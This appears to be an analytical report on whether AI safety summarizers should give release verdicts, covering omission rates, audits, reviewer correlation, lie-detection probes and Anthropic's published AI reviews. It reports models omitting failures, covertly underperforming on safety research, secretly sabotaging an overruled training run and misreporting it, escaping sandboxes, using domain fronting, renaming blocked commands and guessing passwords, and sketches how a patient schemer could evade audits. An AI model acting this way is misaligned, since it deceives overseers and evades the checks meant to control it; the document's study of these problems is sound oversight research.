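These rates could be too high for ordinary work, because Anthropic chose sessions in which the original model had misled the user, and other models are probably more likely to mislead users in them too. The rates could also be too low, because the sessions were shorter than many of those in which Anthropic has seen the problem in practice, and because the model under test hadn't done the work it described and so had less reason to defend that work. This last difference makes the test more like the job of a safety summarizer, which reports on tests that others have run.

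An error rate of 3.7% is low for a single summary, but if it applied to safety briefings, a developer that commissioned twenty of them would have about an even chance of getting at least one that left out something important. Because the models leave out failures and keep successes, a careless summarizer can bias a briefing toward approval in much the same way as a schemer would.

Explicit instructions to report problems don't entirely solve this. In a test on its own infrastructure, Anthropic gave models tasks whose answers could leak through files or tools they weren't supposed to use. Even when the prompt asked Mythos 5 to report any leaks, it failed to do so in about 25% of the episodes in which it had seen one. When the prompt described using leaked information as "cheating", all the models became less likely to mention using it, but when asked directly afterward, they admitted it in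 the vast majority of cases. A board could easily ask its summarizer what it had left out, and an honest but careless one would probably answer truthfully, though a schemer could lie.

Anthropic also scores models on "important omissions", meaning failures to mention facts that the user would clearly find important. One AI model tests the model under study in thousands of simulated situations, and another, the judge, scores the conversations. Anthropic reports "large gains" for Opus 5 on this measure and on its measure of deceiving users. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models. They don't show how often a model leaves out something important, because the judge scores every conversation, including many in which there was nothing to omit.

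Opus 5 also sometimes overdid the disclosure of its own bad behavior, to the point of being dramatic or distracting. Anthropic considers this harmless, but on a page with room for twelve results, a long disclosure about a trivial problem could leave no room for a serious one.

Neither the Opus 5 card nor the September card for Mythos 5.1 lists the coding-summary test among its honesty tests. The September card instead gives how often a model's final report during training contradicted what it had done. Anthropic counted only clear-cut cases. On comparable tasks, the rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

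Sonnet 4.6 misled users in 65.2% of one set of reports and 0.46% of another. Sampling explains part of the difference, because Anthropic chose the coding sessions for their difficulty. The rest is probably because models seem much more willing to omit a failure than to deny one. This supports the audit claim's warning about evidence-only briefings, in which a summarizer can strongly influence readers by leaving things out and has little need to lie.

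Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to say things it knew were false when it judged the harm to be low. A developer that pressed its summarizer for an upbeat briefing might therefore get a misleading one.

### Lapses and scheming

None of these rates measures scheming. A model that doesn't mention a failing test may just be concentrating on its task. Anthropic suggests this explanation, among others, for cases where newer models notice important information and still don't mention it. It treats these as possible alignment failures, since the model was capable of doing better, but they don't show that the model has a hidden goal.

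The difference affects what a developer can conclude from a low score. If omissions are lapses, a model that makes few of them in realistic tests will probably make few in use, and further training can reduce them. A schemer, however, has nothing to gain from hiding a stranger's failed coding test, so it might report every failure there and still leave the deleted log out of a briefing on a model it favored. Opus 4.8's score of 3.7% is therefore good evidence that it isn't careless about coding failures, but only weak evidence about how it would treat a model it wanted approved.

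A finding from OpenAI is harder to classify. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks and changed only how it described their purpose. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities research (work to make AI more powerful). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

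This has more in common with scheming than the coding omissions do. The model hid what it was doing, and the drop in quality was associated with its ethical doubts about the work, so it may have had a motive. OpenAI says that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. But it didn't find the exact cause. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and this could have produced a habit instead of a plan. Even if the model was acting deliberately, it seems to have been avoiding work it objected to, which is different from trying to get another model released.

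A test for refusals would miss this behavior. Mythos 5 declined to help with safety research less often than any other model Anthropic had tested, but a model that accepted every request and then did poor work would also have a low refusal rate.

The same behavior in a summarizer would be hard to spot in its briefing. A summarizer with doubts about its assignment could search the forty results less thoroughly, describe the worrying ones vaguely, and claim that the files were incomplete. If its doubts were about releasing the model, it could slant the briefing against approval. GPT-6 Astra failed most of the graded items under either description, so nobody could have identified the problem from a single piece of its work. OpenAI's own monitors mostly missed it.

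## Whether a verdict makes manipulation easier to audit

A verdict may be easier to audit than an evidence-only briefing. One slanted briefing does little to prove manipulation, because a careless but honest summarizer could have written it. "Approve" is either right or wrong about a given model, so auditors can collect a summarizer's verdicts and count the wrong ones. They can check a verdict in four main ways, but each has a rough equivalent for an evidence-only briefing.

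| Check | With a verdict | With an evidence-only briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Score the verdict after the model has been in use | See whether the page mentioned the problem that occurred |
| Planted unsafe cases | Count how many the summarizer approves | Count how many planted findings reach the page |
| Independent reviewers | Compare their verdicts with the summarizer's | Compare the findings they would have chosen with the summarizer's |
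| A fresh reader | Ask whether the cited findings support the verdict | Ask whether each finding matches its source |

### Scoring verdicts against outcomes

Suppose the summarizer states a probability that the model is safe. Auditors can then calculate a *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

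Here $f_i$ is the stated probability for model $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the model turned out to be safe and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always says 50% scores 0.25. Candor pays under this rule. A summarizer that thinks a model is 70% likely to be safe can expect to score 0.21 if it says so and 0.30 if it says 100%. (A bare "approve" counts as a probability of 1, so for bare verdicts the Brier score is just the share that were wrong.)

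A company makes few deployment decisions, so a scheming summarizer's score may not expose it quickly. Suppose the company makes ten decisions a year and one model in ten is unsafe. A scheming summarizer always gives a 95% chance that the model is safe. An honest one is right 95% of the time and always gives a 95% chance to the answer it favors. In the long run, the schemer's Brier score is about 0.093 and the honest summarizer's is about 0.048, where lower is better. But there is a 35% chance that all ten models in the first year are safe. The schemer would then have a nearly perfect score, and the honest summarizer would have a 40% chance of scoring worse by wrongly rejecting at least one safe model.

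Outcomes also come late, so the unsafe model is already in use by the time the score reveals a bias. A developer that rejects a model never finds out how it would have behaved, just as a court can't see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. An approved model that causes no incident in six months may be safe, or it may have had no opportunity to do harm.

A developer can partly get around this by asking for narrower predictions that it can check sooner, such as "outside testers will not get weapons instructions from this model in the first month". But a summarizer could attach such predictions to individual findings without recommending anything.

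With an evidence-only briefing, auditors have to work backward from an incident. If the released model starts deleting logs on customers' systems, they can check whether the briefing mentioned that it had deleted a log during a test in a simulated office. This is a good way to check for omissions, but it covers only problems the developer's tests had found. Auditors would also have to decide whether half a sentence in the eleventh item of the briefing counts as a mention.

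### Planted unsafe cases

Auditors who don't want to wait for an incident can give the summarizer test results from models they already know to be unsafe. If it wrongly approves such models at a rate $r$, the chance that it approves none of $n$ is $(1-r)^n$. Auditors can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

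$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no false approvals in 60 planted cases, the rate is probably below 5%. If the summarizer gets one case wrong, auditors need about 93 cases to support the same bound. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need 3,000 cases without a mistake.

Sixty unsafe models are hard to obtain. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) made three for a blind test of Anthropic's audits. They trained versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions for comparison. An AI auditing agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits had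 two hours to work out which models had been trained to sabotage.

The researcher classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each benign model one below 50%. Anyone can score these verdicts. Their Brier score is 0.10 at worst, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50% about every model. But three saboteurs is a small sample, and an auditor who missed 63% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

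The AI auditor did much worse without the human researcher. Its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in its notes on individual transcripts, but its report omitted this evidence for the other two models. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores, some of which contained explicit statements that the model intended to sabotage Anthropic.

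The AI auditor's job was much like a summarizer's, and it left out the most important evidence with no apparent motive. Treutlein and colleagues think the sabotage got lost among many examples of erratic behavior, which even the benign models showed. They say the AI auditor would have succeeded on its own if the comparison had been with the publicly released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves less. They also warn that nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their behavior, so the audit doesn't show that the same method would catch a schemer.

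Auditors noticed the AI auditor's failure because they knew which models were saboteurs and could look for the missing evidence in its report. They could test an evidence-only summarizer the same way. If each planted case contains three worrying results, the summarizer has 180 chances to omit one across 60 cases, although results from the same case aren't independent. Planted cases are therefore only a modest argument for verdicts. A verdict adds information mainly when the summarizer reports a worrying result and then explains it away, because the verdict shows how much weight the summarizer gave that result.

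Both versions of the test assume that the summarizer can't tell planted cases from real ones. A schemer that approves every unsafe model except those it recognizes as planted would have to recognize about 99% of planted cases to have an even chance of passing 60 in a row. A more cautious schemer would give a false verdict only when it was certain that a case was real. It could pass every test even if it was bad at recognizing planted cases, because it would treat doubtful cases as planted. But it would also give honest verdicts in some real cases.

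### Comparing the summarizer with independent reviewers

If the developer also asks two independent reviewers, a schemer gets a unanimous recommendation to approve an unsafe model only when both of them miss the problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often that happens. If the reviewers miss a share $p_1$ and $p_2$ of unsafe models and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both miss a share

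$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two reviewers who each miss 10% of unsafe models would both miss only 1% if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would both miss $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09$, or 5.5%.

Several groups have measured how strongly AI models' errors correlate. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of open-weight models (models anyone can download) to judge the same factual claims. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the correlations among ten AI judges of chatbot answers. The last column of the table applies these studies' figures to two reviewers who each miss 10%.

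| Measurement | Error correlation | Both reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, for comparison | 0 | 1% |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, averages for groups of at least five judges | 0.13 to 0.28 | 2.2% to 3.5% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, text answers | 0.25 | 3.3% |
| Kohli, average pair | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Kohli, most correlated pair | 0.60 | 6.4% |

Adding more AI reviewers soon stops helping. With $k$ judges and an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, Kohli estimates the number of independent votes they are worth as

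$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

Kohli's nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* were worth 3.51. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong. The panel did no better than its best member. A board that hears "nine out of nine AI reviewers approve" should therefore treat this as two or three independent opinions.

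Choosing reviewers from different companies seems to help only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text), the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different ones. The share of false claims that both accepted barely changed, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier. Improving the reviewers' accuracy helps more. If two reviewers each miss 10%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving each reviewer's misses instead reduces them to 2.0%. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also tend to have more correlated errors.

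These correlations come from honest mistakes on questions quite unlike deployment decisions. They don't show how often reviewers would all approve an unsafe model if they shared the summarizer's goal, as copies of it might. A human reviewer or a weaker, older AI model may be less accurate but is less likely to share that goal.

Auditors can also check definite statements without knowing the right answer, by asking the summarizer in separate conversations whether the model is safe to release and whether it is unsafe to release. If it answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues use paired claims like these to calculate the minimum number of errors that two models share. The check is good at finding a model that tends to answer yes, but a schemer can easily pass it by giving consistent false answers.

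Even if the summarizer gives no verdict, auditors can check its one-page briefing for slant by giving all forty test results to one group of independent reviewers and only the briefing to another. If two of ten reviewers would approve after reading the results and seven of ten would approve after reading the briefing, the briefing is probably slanted.

In some ways this is a better test than comparing verdicts, because it measures how the briefing affects its readers. But it takes more work, because each briefing needs a new group of readers.

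### Asking whether the evidence supports the conclusion

A fresh reader gets the verdict and the findings cited for it, and judges whether the verdict follows from them. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) did a thorough version of this check in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and tests suggested that Gemini fell short.

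The reviewers disputed the premise about stealth with two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a bad software release caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send millions of orders in 45 minutes and lose more than $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a single harmful change, so nobody had to be stealthy.

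The reviewers also wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments against the safety case. One was that the tests couldn't support the conclusion, partly because DeepMind hadn't shown that Gemini was trying its best. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on these particular tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities.

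Barrett and colleagues could challenge the premise about stealth because DeepMind had written down its conclusion and the steps leading to it. A list of test scores would not have included that premise. A board member reading the list might have assumed the same thing, and no reviewer would have known to challenge it. This supports the claim that a verdict makes manipulation easier to audit, but more so when the verdict comes with a full argument than when it is the single line "recommend approval", which gives a reviewer very little to challenge.

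Even DeepMind's claim was too vague in places. The safety case didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. "Recommend approval" leaves open which uses the recommendation covers, which safeguards it assumes and how much risk it accepts. If the recommendation turned out to be wrong, the summarizer could defend it by giving it a narrower meaning.

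The review took six people about a day a week for three months. A board that must decide within days would probably use AI readers instead, but these are much worse at detecting missing facts than added or altered ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on medical notes into which the researchers had put single errors. It measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below a correct version, where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Across eight judge designs, the results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing one.

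*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar gap for AI reviewers of answer lists. Two models caught 71% and 86% of planted wrong entries but only 10% and 15% of planted omissions. A larger model found 37.5% of the omissions, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions for every list that was already correct.

A fresh reader who sees only the briefing would probably pass it even if it left out two of the three worrying results, because the remaining findings do support "approve". Fox and colleagues found that it partly helps to list the facts in the source first and then check the note for each one. One version caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both failed when the note still mentioned the missing fact somewhere else.

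Unlike these medical judges, a developer already has a list of the forty tests, so a reader can go through it and check whether the page reports each worrying result. This check works equally well with or without a verdict, and it catches the omission that checking the verdict alone would miss.

### Asking what the summary left out

Auditors can also ask the summarizer itself. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which this worked. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research assistant on a fictional project to remove certain concepts from an AI model during training. Gemini objected to the latest experiment, but the project lead overruled it. Gemini then secretly replaced the file that specified what to remove with one full of zeros, so the training ran normally but removed nothing.

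Gemini then reported that the run had completed successfully and didn't mention the change. The project lead asked specific questions, including whether the run had used the approved file and whether the summary left out any local changes. Gemini admitted what it had done. It later said the questions "left me no room to lie by omission".

A summarizer can give a verdict on a document, as Claude models did in reviews that Anthropic has published. If it states that "this page includes every result that would make a reasonable board hesitate", it makes a claim that auditors can check, without recommending release. A developer could require this statement and forbid the recommendation. That would keep much of the benefit for auditors, although an assurance that nothing is missing might also make a board too confident.

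This is one transcript, which the researchers found by looking for striking behavior. In 20 runs of the same scenario, Gemini intervened without permission 19 times and hid it 11 times, but Lynch and colleagues don't report how often it told the truth when asked directly. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once, and the other ten models never did in 20 runs each. By the $3/n$ rule, zero cases in 20 runs means only that a model's rate of hiding interventions in this scenario is probably below 15%.

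### Whether lies are easier to catch than omissions

A scheming summarizer could lie when asked for a verdict. Asking still helps auditors if lies are easier to catch than omissions. In one sense they clearly are, because an auditor can find a contradiction between a false statement and the records. To show that an omission was misleading, an auditor has to establish that the summarizer knew the fact, that the fact mattered, and that the report should have included it.

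In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had another AI model check nine models' reports against records of what they had done under pressure in simulated office and shopping tasks. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its search allowance and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the ones the user wanted gone. Of the 414 deceptive reports that the checker could classify, 343 contained a false claim and 69 concealed something.

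The ratio is surprising because Anthropic's coding tests suggested that models are much more willing to omit a failure than to deny one. The tasks differ, but the checker may also have missed omissions, as AI judges of medical notes do. If so, the true share of concealment is higher than these counts suggest.

Developers can also check the model's activations with a *probe*, a small classifier that estimates whether the model is lying. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on both prompted and spontaneous deception. When a prompt had told the model to deceive, the probe scored the deceptive answer higher than the truthful one in 90% to 100% of pairs. When the model had deceived without being told to, the figure was only 53% to 72%, where 50% is chance. At its normal threshold, the probe flagged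 9% of a smaller model's spontaneous deceptions and 2% of a larger model's.

This result is only limited evidence that omissions are harder to detect. Although the spontaneous deceptions mostly misled through omission, euphemism or selective framing, the two groups also differed in whether the model had instructions to lie, and some of the "deceptive" answers disclosed the damaging fact almost as clearly as the truthful ones. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) varied the type of lie used to train probes and found that whether fabrication, exaggeration or omission was easiest to detect depended on the dataset and on the part of the model that the probe read.

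The most encouraging results come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which tests probes designed to detect statements the model believes to be false. In one test, two models both denied having a certain hidden goal. The denial was true for one and a lie for the other, so a reader couldn't tell from the text which model was lying. A probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

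The same researchers monitor a model's actions by adding a question, such as whether it did anything the user hadn't asked for, supplying the answer "No", and measuring how the model's activations respond. If the model did something unrequested and didn't mention it, the "No" is a false statement that the probe can detect. Developers could test a summarizer's claim that its page is complete in the same way. The probes aren't meant to detect true but misleading statements, which a scheming summarizer would use in an evidence-only briefing.

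These probes may be less useful for a verdict like "recommend approval". A schemer that wants the model released could recommend that sincerely. It would be lying only if it said something it believed to be false, such as "I think this model is safe". The verdict therefore has to be a statement of fact, not just advice, for lie detection to apply.

Earlier probes did badly on models that researchers had trained to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested three detectors. When a prompt asked for lies, the detectors' error rates, averaged across lies and honest answers, were 15% to 19%. On models trained to lie, one detector reached 65% accuracy and the other two did little or no better than guessing. Cooney and colleagues concluded that lie detectors couldn't support confident claims about what a model believes. The probes in *Telling FIBS* worked well in the same kind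 of setting a few months later, so the technology is improving. Neither group had a model that had started scheming on its own, and such a model might represent its lies differently.

### A schemer that waits

The hardest case for auditors is a schemer that gives accurate verdicts until a decision matters enough to it. Until then, if it is as competent as an honest summarizer, it will have the same Brier score and the same results on planted cases. A good record rules out careless summarizers and impatient schemers, but it doesn't help the board tell a patient schemer from an honest summarizer, and it may give the schemer more influence over the board's decision.

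The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Auditors therefore may not find the plan in the model's written reasoning. This also weakens some of the results above. For example, the best detector that Cooney and colleagues tested on trained liars, which was right 82% of the time, was an AI judge that read the model's reasoning.

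Patience does have a cost for the schemer, since the developer gets honest verdicts while it waits. The developer can raise that cost with planted cases. Suppose one genuinely unsafe model comes up each year and auditors add nine planted ones that the summarizer can't distinguish from it. A false approval then has a 10% chance of helping a real model and a 90% chance of exposing the schemer. If a release is worth $G$ to the schemer and exposure costs it $S$, lying pays only when

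$$0.1\,G > 0.9\,S$$

or when $G$ is more than nine times $S$. This needs only nine planted cases a year, far fewer than the 60 needed to establish a 5% error rate. It fails if the schemer can identify the real case or doesn't care what happens after the release.

Removing the verdict wouldn't stop a patient schemer, which could wait and slant an evidence-only briefing instead. The best checks against it don't depend on past behavior, such as asking independent reviewers about the current model or comparing the current page with all forty results. If auditors want the summarizer's verdict for such a comparison, they can collect it and keep it sealed until the board has decided.

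## Published cases in which an AI model judged a safety assessment

By April 2026, Anthropic's system cards had begun to include a short section called "Claude's review of this assessment", in which one Claude model judges whether the company has fairly described the alignment of another. These reviews don't recommend approval, but they are probably the nearest public precedent for a summarizer's verdict, because a model is telling readers how far to trust a safety assessment that most of them can't check.

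### The review of Opus 4.8

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, staff gave a near-final draft of Opus 4.8's alignment assessment to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company had decided not to release generally. Mythos Preview could also read many of the company's internal Slack channels, including those that held the vast majority of the discussion about the assessment, and could direct subagents (other AI instances) to investigate particular points.

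In the prompt, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to compare the draft with those discussions and look for material misrepresentations, missing concerns and other important shortfalls. Anthropic also said it didn't want to publish competitively sensitive information, pointers to ways of misusing the model, or claims it couldn't stand behind. It asked for a short opinion that could be published under the same limits. Mythos Preview might have written a blunter opinion for a board than it did for the public.

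Mythos Preview called the draft assessment broadly accurate and candid, and reported "no false statements and no evidence of bad-faith omission". It also named three weak points. The most serious concerned a trend that had worried Anthropic's staff, in which Opus 4.8 speculated during training about how its answers would be graded. The draft concluded that this hadn't affected the model's outward behavior. Mythos Preview objected that no evaluation specifically tested for *training-gaming*, which means aiming for a good score in training instead of doing the task as intended.

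Another weak point was that Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle, although its internal activations suggested it knew it was taking a shortcut. Mythos Preview thought the draft should connect the user reports of this behavior with the evidence from the activations. It also asked the authors to confirm that a claim about transcripts from late in training held for the version they were shipping.

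Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of training-gaming. But it still wrote in the published list of key findings that the trend "did not translate to more unwanted outward behavior", without mentioning the missing test. A board member who read only that list would have missed the main criticism, which appears on the next page.

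Like the review of Google DeepMind's safety case, this case gives the audit claim some support, because Mythos Preview could object to the missing test only after the draft had stated a conclusion that depended on it.

### A copied verdict

Mythos Preview at first found information about its own earlier review of the card for Opus 4.7, the previous model, and produced a very similar review. It worked from scratch only after Anthropic asked it not to read or rely on discussion of earlier reviews and told it where it might come across them.

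The verdict in the copied review would have been the same whatever the new draft contained, so it provided no evidence about that draft. If Anthropic had published the review, readers would have seen two favorable verdicts six weeks apart and might have counted them as two judgments.

A model that isn't scheming may still copy an earlier answer because it treats the answer as a good template. But Anthropic's solution depends on the model's cooperation, because the company asked the model to avoid the earlier reviews and doesn't describe removing them. Hiding the reviews from the model would be a stronger safeguard.

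### Five reviews compared

The five reviews published between April and July 2026 used much the same method. Each reviewer read a draft of the alignment section and had access to internal Slack discussions. The blog post *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026) quotes the first review at length, and All Things How, a technology site, reports that Anthropic broadly agreed with it. The other four are in Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.8, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for Sonnet 5 and for Opus 5.

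| Model assessed | Reviewer | Verdict on the assessment | Main criticisms | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (April) | Mythos Preview | A fair summary | Some summary points milder than the details; time pressure; thin evidence from internal use | Broad agreement |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Mythos Preview | Broadly accurate and candid | No test for training-gaming; early stopping not clearly connected across sections; one claim to confirm | Broadly reasonable |
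| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos Preview | Represents the internal picture honestly | Doesn't cover every problem fixed during development, or the reasons for decisions behind some regressions | Broadly reasonable, but slightly too warm |
| Sonnet 5 (June) | Mythos Preview | No material misrepresentations | Two internal concerns not fully reflected; one passage gentler than the internal version | No separate comment |
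| Opus 5 (July) | Mythos 5 | Honest and often self-critical | Nothing on how the model directs other AI agents; overconfidence understated | Broadly reasonable; new tests planned |

(The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section with the same title.)

All five verdicts are favorable, which could mean either that the drafts were fair or that the reviewers pass almost anything. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), proposed giving the reviewer versions of the summary altered to be unreasonable to various degrees. The results would show how strongly a favorable verdict indicates that a draft is fair. If the reviewer passes every fair draft and half of the misleading ones, a favorable verdict only doubles the odds that a draft is fair, but if it passes 5% of the misleading ones, a favorable verdict multiplies those odds by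 20. Anthropic published no pass rate for misleading drafts alongside the reviews.

The criticisms are more informative than the verdicts. Mythos 5 reported that the Opus 5 draft didn't discuss how the model behaves when it directs other AI agents, and Anthropic said it would add such settings to future assessments. Internal reports and early measurements suggested that Opus 5 could pass on its subagents' claims to users without checking them. A summarizer that divided forty test results among subagents could do the same.

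Mythos 5 also found that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. The published review, written in the company's voice, ends with a statement that Anthropic made revisions in response. Anthropic reports overconfident claims "often followed by theatrical retractions" in its published list of user feedback, but gives none of the internal measurements there. Because reviewers comment on a draft that the public doesn't see, readers often can't tell which criticisms still apply to the final version.

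### How a verdict can drift from its findings

When Mythos Preview reviewed the assessment of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it also gave Anthropic a list of possible concerns. Anthropic thought the review's tone was slightly more favorable than those concerns justified.

This is a small, real example of what both sides of the argument describe. Readers of the card see the favorable verdict without the list of concerns, so it could reassure them more than it should. Staff could notice the discrepancy because they had both the verdict and the list. A developer that collects a verdict should therefore also collect the reviewer's private list of concerns and give the board both.

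In the same review, Mythos Preview mistakenly wrote about "my alignment properties", although the model under assessment was Mythos 5. Anthropic corrected this in a note. A reviewer that believes it is judging itself has a reason to be lenient, and Anthropic later measured a slight leniency toward Claude in Mythos 5.1. But the mistake may have been only a slip of wording, and the review's warm tone could be ordinary politeness.

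Mythos Preview revised its Sonnet 5 review after a brief conversation with a person about what the section should cover. It had initially raised a minor concern that the draft omitted two regressions in how Sonnet 5 followed messaging guidelines for suicidal users, a subject Anthropic considers outside the scope of the alignment assessment. It had also raised a concern that the draft said too little about leaks of confidential information, but after investigating, it concluded that such leaks hadn't become more common overall. The final review omits both concerns, but Anthropic describes them in the caption.

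These may have been sensible corrections, but they show that a developer can influence a reviewer's verdict by discussing it with the reviewer, and that readers would find out only if the developer told them.

### Fair to the internal record

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic asked Mythos Preview whether the assessment accurately summarized the company's internal investigations, not whether the assessment was right about the model. He adds that the prompt didn't read like full permission for the model to say what it really thought. If staff have overlooked a danger, a report that omits it is still a fair summary of what they know.

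Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, defends the method in the same post. Outsiders can't read the company's Slack, and its staff have reasons to want a favorable answer to a messy question about their own fairness. Thomas argues that it is easier to trust a company not to lie outright about a model's answer than to trust the company's judgment of itself. This applies the audit claim to the developer, because a false report of what the model wrote would be a definite lie.

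However, a company can mislead without lying about any single answer. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of writing a favorable review of a poor draft. A company that ran it five times would get at least one favorable review with probability

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

and could publish that one truthfully. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and it disclosed both the copied review and the conversation about Sonnet 5. But its example suggests that a developer should publish the number of runs as well as the result.

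Thomas's argument also assumes that people understand the judge's character fairly well. Mowshowitz's post gives reasons to doubt this for Mythos Preview. In one case, a user asked it to move some code while the classifier that approves its commands was down. Over about 70 exchanges, it tried roughly 25 ways to run commands anyway. In Anthropic's coding-summary tests, it also left out important problems more than a quarter of the time. Mowshowitz suggests letting selected outsiders question the judge at length while it still has internal access, with monitoring to prevent leaks, so that they could ask questions the company had not.

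The reviews also cover only one part of each card. Anthropic rates alignment risk in a different section, so none of these verdicts applies to that rating. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company corrected the executive summary, which had given the alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low".

More serious problems can also lie outside the section the model reviewed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons failed to cover the contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. A reader would not have learned this from a Claude model's finding that the alignment section was honest.

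### The higher risk rating and the website incidents

In its July 24 card for Opus 5, Anthropic still rated alignment risk very low. Three weeks later it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In September, Anthropic said it had raised the estimate because it was more uncertain after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. According to the same card, an outside tester found that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in its *sandbox*, the sealed test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident low severity.

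In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

None of the four reviews from May to July included a warning that this might happen. Mythos Preview came closest when it commented that the Sonnet 5 draft didn't fully reflect a pattern of "approval-shortcutting", but it didn't explain the term.

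The assessments themselves contained better warnings. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 occasionally got past a network barrier during evaluations, for example by *domain fronting*, which disguises the site a request is going to. The model reasoned that this was "getting into evasion territory" and then went ahead. Mythos 5 also used domain fronting, and when a security check blocked a command, it renamed the command. An early version of Opus 5 guessed passwords after a service accidentally logged it out.

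Each kind of workaround appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored, but that rate would still allow up to 10,000 cases in 100 million completions. Anthropic had disclosed the behavior, so the reviewers had little reason to complain of an omission. The prompt didn't cover questions about risk, such as whether the behavior meant that a model might act against the company's wishes on a real website.

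Any reviewer working from internal records would have missed at least one incident. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police complained it had taken two months for anyone to detect and report this. In July there would have been no Slack discussion of it for a model to find.

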